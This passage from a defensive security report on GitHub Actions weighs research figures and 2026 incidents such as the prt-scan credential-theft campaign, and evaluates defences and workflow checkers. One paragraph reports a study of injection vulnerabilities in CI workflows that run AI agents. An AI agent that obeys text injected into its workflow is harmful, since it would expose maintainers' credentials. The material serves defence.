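The researchers then ran 39 of the flagged jobs and recorded what each step requested from GitHub. Of these, 38 fitted the definition, but only 14 did when the researchers left out three permissions that only let a job read what is already public on a public repository. They had chosen the jobs for variety, so the proportion is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the flagged jobs would have given an intruder little extra access.

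Moazen and colleagues also cite an older study by Koishybayev and colleagues, in which 99.8% of workflows had write access to the repository when they should have had only read access. The two studies define the problem differently, so comparing 99.8% with 46.3% does not show how much practice has improved.

### Privileged triggers, by four definitions

Abrokwah and Ghaleb found no workflow in their random sample of 382 that exposed a privileged trigger to a fork's code. A sample of that size could still miss a mistake that affects up to about 0.8% of workflows.

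A larger comparison gives a range. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran nine checkers on 2,722 workflows from popular repositories belonging to nine large technology companies. Four of the checkers look for privileged triggers such as `pull_request_target`, and they flagged very different numbers of files:

| Checker | What it flags | Workflows flagged | Share |
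|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | the trigger, whatever the job does next | 184 | 6.8% |
| poutine | the trigger together with a risky later step | 112 | 4.1% |
| Scorecard | use of the trigger that clearly lets outside code run | 11 | 0.4% |
| Semgrep | the trigger together with a checkout of the pull request's code | 10 | 0.4% |

Many projects use the trigger only to label pull requests, so zizmor's figure is far too high as an estimate of exploitable workflows. Semgrep's figure is too low because its rule would not match a workflow like Nx's, which never fetched the fork's code. These companies are also probably more careful than most projects.

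Workflows that contain AI agents may be worse. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) covers 13,392 of them from 10,792 repositories. A purpose-built checker flagged 519, and the researchers confirmed that 496 (3.7% of the total) were exploitable, meaning an attack would work, whether or not anyone had carried one out. The researchers reported 187 previously unknown cases to maintainers and received 26 replies. In 24 of those cases, the maintainers accepted or fixed the problem. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-using actions the researchers examined explicitly control who may start them.

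### Unpinned actions and self-hosted runners

Unpinned actions are by far the most common weakness. Only 6.3% of the workflows Abrokwah and Ghaleb studied pinned even one action to its hash, with 15.8% for Java and 2.7% for Python. Fares and colleagues labelled 54 of their workflows by hand and found 330 unpinned dependencies in 45 of them, though they had picked the 54 to include complex and risky files. An unpinned action does harm only if somebody takes control of it, as happened at tj-actions, so these figures describe exposure to a future attack on a third party.

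Self-hosted runners on public projects are harder to count because a workflow file gives the runner's label, but not whether the machine persists between jobs or which outsiders need approval. After the PyTorch demonstration, Khan and Stawinski also searched logs and identified thousands of exposed repositories, but without a total, that count doesn't show what share of repositories is exposed.

### Repairs that stop at the main branch

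Nx removed its title check from the main branch but was attacked through an old branch that still had it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often projects leave a fix incomplete in this way in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*. They used zizmor to compare workflow files before and after 1.9 million changes and found 69,865 security fixes in 24,238 projects. They then checked the projects' release branches, which maintainers keep to update older versions.

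Of 474,490 release branches, 47.3% still had the weakness, 16.6% did not, and the rest lacked the workflow file. When maintainers deliberately carried a fix over to a release branch, it took a median of 243 days. The branches with the weakness were all in about 30% of the projects.

Among branches that still had the workflow file, 91.6% kept an unpinned action that the main branch had fixed, and 33.0% kept a dangerous trigger that it had fixed. The old triggers matter less since December 2025, when GitHub began loading `pull_request_target` workflows only from the default branch. The unpinned actions are still a risk because a push to a release branch runs that branch's own workflow file, often to build a version that people will install.

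### prt-scan: 500 pull requests as a field test

In spring 2026, an attacker targeted hundreds of projects through pull requests, which gives some idea of how many flagged workflows are exploitable. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* describes six waves between 11 March and 3 April, all from one person or group. The attacker searched for projects that used `pull_request_target` and sent them well over 500 pull requests containing code to steal credentials. The last account sent more than 475 of these in 26 hours. SafeDep's *prt-scan* gives a lower count for that account, at least 256, probably because it was published while the wave was still running.

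Wiz analysed more than 450 of the attempts and found that fewer than 10% had succeeded. Most victims were small hobby projects that lost only the job's temporary GitHub token. A few lost longer-lived credentials, including AWS keys and tokens for Cloudflare and Netlify. The attacker also compromised two npm packages that shared a maintainer, affecting 106 versions.

The true share of vulnerable projects among prt-scan's targets was probably higher than 10%, because the success rate depended as much on the attacker's skill as on the projects' weaknesses. Wiz thinks an AI model wrote much of the attacker's code, and some of it made no sense, such as a Rust build file in a Python project. Two of the attack's five stages needed a token with write access, which the attacker usually did not have. A few weeks earlier, hackerbot-claw had adapted its attacks to a handful of projects and, by Datadog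 Security Labs' count, ran code in more than half of them.

Well-known projects such as Sentry and NixOS blocked the attack. Wiz credits required approval for first-time contributors, limits on who could start a workflow, and workflows that ran only when particular files changed. It is unclear how approval helped, because GitHub's approval setting does not hold back `pull_request_target` workflows. Either the projects had built their own approval step into the workflow, or the setting held back only their ordinary `pull_request` jobs.

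### Read-only tokens

An owner can make the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only in the repository's settings, and a workflow's author can then grant it the extra permissions it needs. Once the author lists any permission, GitHub sets all unlisted ones to none. The safest habit is to start the workflow file with an empty permissions list and add permissions job by job.

prt-scan provides good evidence for this control. One stage of the attack tried to push a new workflow that would print the project's stored secrets, as the intruders did at Aqua. With a read-only token that stage fails, and the thief gets only what the job already holds.

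Making the GitHub token read-only doesn't protect other credentials in the job. In one prt-scan case, the first stage found only the GitHub token, but a background program kept monitoring and captured an AWS secret key when a test step loaded it minutes later. It missed the matching key ID, without which the secret key is of little use. Read-only permissions also didn't protect TanStack's cache.

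Restricting the GITHUB_TOKEN's permissions requires finding out what each job needs, since a missing permission makes the job fail. A larger drawback is that GitHub sets permissions for whole jobs. In 42 overprivileged jobs that Moazen and colleagues ran, an average of six steps per job could write to the repository, but only one needed to. Their system, Granite, keeps the real token away from the steps and checks each step's requests against a list. It stopped ten attacks that had worked on GitHub's normal runner, and slowed steps by an average of 7.9%. But it needs a self-hosted runner and protects only the GITHUB_TOKEN.

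### Secrets released only to approved jobs

A protected environment can withhold a secret from jobs that run on the wrong branch or that no reviewer has approved. The branch rule would have stopped the intruders at PyTorch and Nx. It has to be stricter for releases that start from a tag. At Trivy the intruder created the version tag, so a rule that accepted any version tag would have let the job through. A reviewer might have noticed that nobody had planned a release.

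The main drawback of gating secrets is that a reviewer has to be available for every release. Reviewers can also judge only what they can see, and at TanStack they would not have seen the poisoned cache. The evidence for gated secrets is weaker than for read-only tokens. It comes from working backwards through individual attacks, without a count of attempts against projects with and without the gate.

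In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub proposed scoped secrets, which an owner could tie to a branch, an environment or a specific workflow file. Tying a secret to one file would stop attackers who add a new workflow, as GhostAction did. At PyTorch and Nx, the workflow file was genuine and only a script it called had changed, so the owner would also have needed to restrict the branch. GitHub also plans to stop giving everyone with write access the right to manage secrets.

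### Egress filtering and the sites it has to allow

An egress filter would have blocked the connections that the Codecov and tj-actions attacks relied on, but it would not have stopped prt-scan, which used no outside server. The attacker's code printed what it found in the job's log, lightly encoded, and posted later finds as comments on the pull request. Any usable filter has to let the log through, and the comments were also ordinary requests to GitHub. A read-only token would have prevented the comments but not the leak through the log.

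The same problem affects every approved site where strangers can have accounts. A filter that allows a code host, package registry or cloud storage service by domain name also allows uploads to an attacker's account there. The Trivy malware used GitHub as a fallback for the same reason.

GitHub's planned firewall for hosted runners could narrow the gap, because owners could restrict the type of request as well as the address. For instance, a job could download packages from a registry but not upload to it. GitHub intends to run the firewall outside the virtual machine, so an intruder with administrator rights inside the machine cannot switch it off.

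Filters also break builds. A project has to list every address its tools use, and a new dependency may download files from an address not on the list. GitHub plans a monitoring mode that records each connection with the step and command that made it, so owners can draw up the list before they enforce it. The list is short for a job that only publishes a finished package, but for a large test suite it may be so long that the filter offers little protection.

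### What workflow checkers find and miss

A static checker reads a workflow file without running it and reports patterns that are known to be dangerous. Fares and colleagues tested several against their 54 hand-labelled files:

| Checker | Weaknesses tested | Warnings that were correct | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | seven kinds, including injection and excessive permissions | 23% | 59% |
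| poutine | the same seven | 57% | 11% |
| Scorecard | excessive permissions, injection, privileged triggers | 61% | 60% |
| Semgrep | injection | 73% | 57% |
| Semgrep | privileged triggers | 100% | 33% (one of three) |
| frizbee | unpinned dependencies | 100% | 73% |

The files contained 71 weaknesses of the seven kinds. zizmor found about 42 of them and raised about 140 false alarms, while poutine found about eight and raised about six false alarms.

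Ma and colleagues report far better results for zizmor than Fares and colleagues do. On 200 randomly chosen files, 96.8% of its warnings were correct and it found 99.1% of the weaknesses. They used a newer version, which may explain some of the difference, but the method probably matters more. Ma and colleagues judged each of zizmor's warnings, then looked for anything it had missed. Fares and colleagues labelled the files themselves and compared the labels with the warnings afterwards. A reviewer who starts from a warning is likely to accept the tool's definition of a weakness. For instance, zizmor warns when `actions/checkout` leaves its token on disk. That warning describes the file accurately, but the leftover token is often harmless. The results from Ma and colleagues mostly show that zizmor applies its own rules accurately, while those from Fares and colleagues mostly show that many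 of its warnings do not matter much.

Neither study tested CodeQL, GitHub's own checker. Fares and colleagues left it out because one of its components is not open source and they could not run its workflow rules on their own machines.

For a basic setup, Fares and colleagues recommend poutine together with actionlint, which mainly catches errors in how a workflow is written. This combination produces few false alarms, but poutine missed almost nine in ten of the weaknesses it checks for. A public project that holds publishing keys would probably do better with zizmor, starting with its warnings about triggers and injection. Zizmor is also fast, taking about a tenth of a second per file, compared with 28 seconds for Semgrep.

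A checker cannot read the repository's settings, and developers can ignore its warnings. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged Trivy's workflow three months before the theft. Requiring the check for changes to workflow files would help, because the developer would have to deal with the warning before the file goes live.

### Splitting a build-and-publish job

Suppose a small JavaScript library publishes from a single job. When a maintainer creates a release, the job installs the dependencies, runs the tests, builds the package and uploads it to npm with a stored token. A malicious dependency can steal that token, because all of these steps run on one machine.

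The maintainers can divide the work between two jobs and replace the token with trusted publishing:

```yaml
on:
  release:
    types: [published]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT_HASH
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
      - run: npm pack
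      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@COMMIT_HASH
        with:
          name: package
          path: "*.tgz"
  publish:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: release
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@COMMIT_HASH
        with:
          name: package
          path: dist
      - run: npm publish ./dist/*.tgz --ignore-scripts
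```

The first job runs all the outside code and saves the finished package as an artifact. The second job starts on a new machine, downloads the package and uploads it to npm. It never installs a dependency or runs anything from the package. It puts the download in a separate folder so that npm does not read a settings file that an attacker has added to the artifact.

Outside the file, the maintainers also have to require a reviewer for the `release` environment and name that environment in npm's trusted-publishing settings. Without the npm setting, someone with write access could delete the `environment` line and publish without approval.

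| Where the thief's code runs | Credentials within reach | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The original single job | the npm token, and a GITHUB_TOKEN with whatever rights the job has | publish any version from any computer until somebody revokes the token |
| The new build job | a GITHUB_TOKEN that can only read the code, and any password the build needs for private dependencies | alter the package before the second job publishes it |
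| The new publishing job | a short-lived npm credential | publish malicious versions while the credential lasts |

Separating the build and publishing jobs protects the publishing credential but not the package, so the build job still needs to pin its dependencies and avoid restoring a cache. The publishing job is safer mainly because it uses only one action and one command, and a maintainer can check both.

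Splitting the work into two jobs makes the workflow more complicated. Moazen and colleagues note that jobs do not share files, so whoever writes the workflow has to pass everything between them explicitly. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found that larger workflows fail more often and take longer to repair, but this is a correlation, and a workflow of two short jobs is still small.

### How much of GitHub's 2026 roadmap has arrived

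GitHub published its plan on 26 March 2026 with target dates in months. Two of its six main items had reached users by November:

| Item | Target set in March | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfiles for actions | general release in 6 months | released on 28 October, about a month late |
| Rules on who and what may start a workflow | preview in 3–6 months, general release in 6 | available since June |
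| Scoped secrets | preview in 3–6 months, general release in 6 | target only |
| Separate permission for managing secrets | general release in 3–6 months | target only |
| Live stream of job activity to the owner's own storage | preview in 3–6 months, general release in 6–9 | target only |
| Egress firewall for hosted runners | preview in 6–9 months | target only |

GitHub may miss its target dates, so owners should check its release notes before relying on any of the last four. Even on schedule, the firewall would only be in preview by the end of December.

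GitHub's rules on starting workflows have a trial mode that lists the runs they would have blocked but lets them continue. A large organisation can use this mode to find the workflows that depend on `pull_request_target` before forbidding the trigger.

The limit on cache writes, the hold on suspicious runs and version 7 of `actions/checkout` were among the year's most useful changes, though they were not among these six items. They work without the owner having to write a policy, so they can also protect hobby projects like the ones that prt-scan broke into.

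### GitLab runs a fork's pipeline in the fork

When an outsider proposes a change from a fork, GitHub runs the job in the receiving project but withholds that project's secrets. GitLab, which also hosts code and runs builds, by default runs the fork's pipeline (its name for a set of jobs) in the fork. The pipeline uses the contributor's own settings and variables, so it has no access to the receiving project's secrets.

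A member of the receiving project can choose to run the fork's pipeline there instead, for example because the tests need a password. The pipeline then uses the fork's configuration with the receiving project's runners and variables, so the outsider's code may be able to read the secrets. The risk is much the same as with a `pull_request_target` job that runs a fork's code, except that an outsider cannot start the pipeline alone. GitLab therefore relies on the member to read the changes first, including the pipeline's configuration file. Maintainers can limit the damage by marking a variable as protected, which normally restricts it to pipelines on protected branches and tags.
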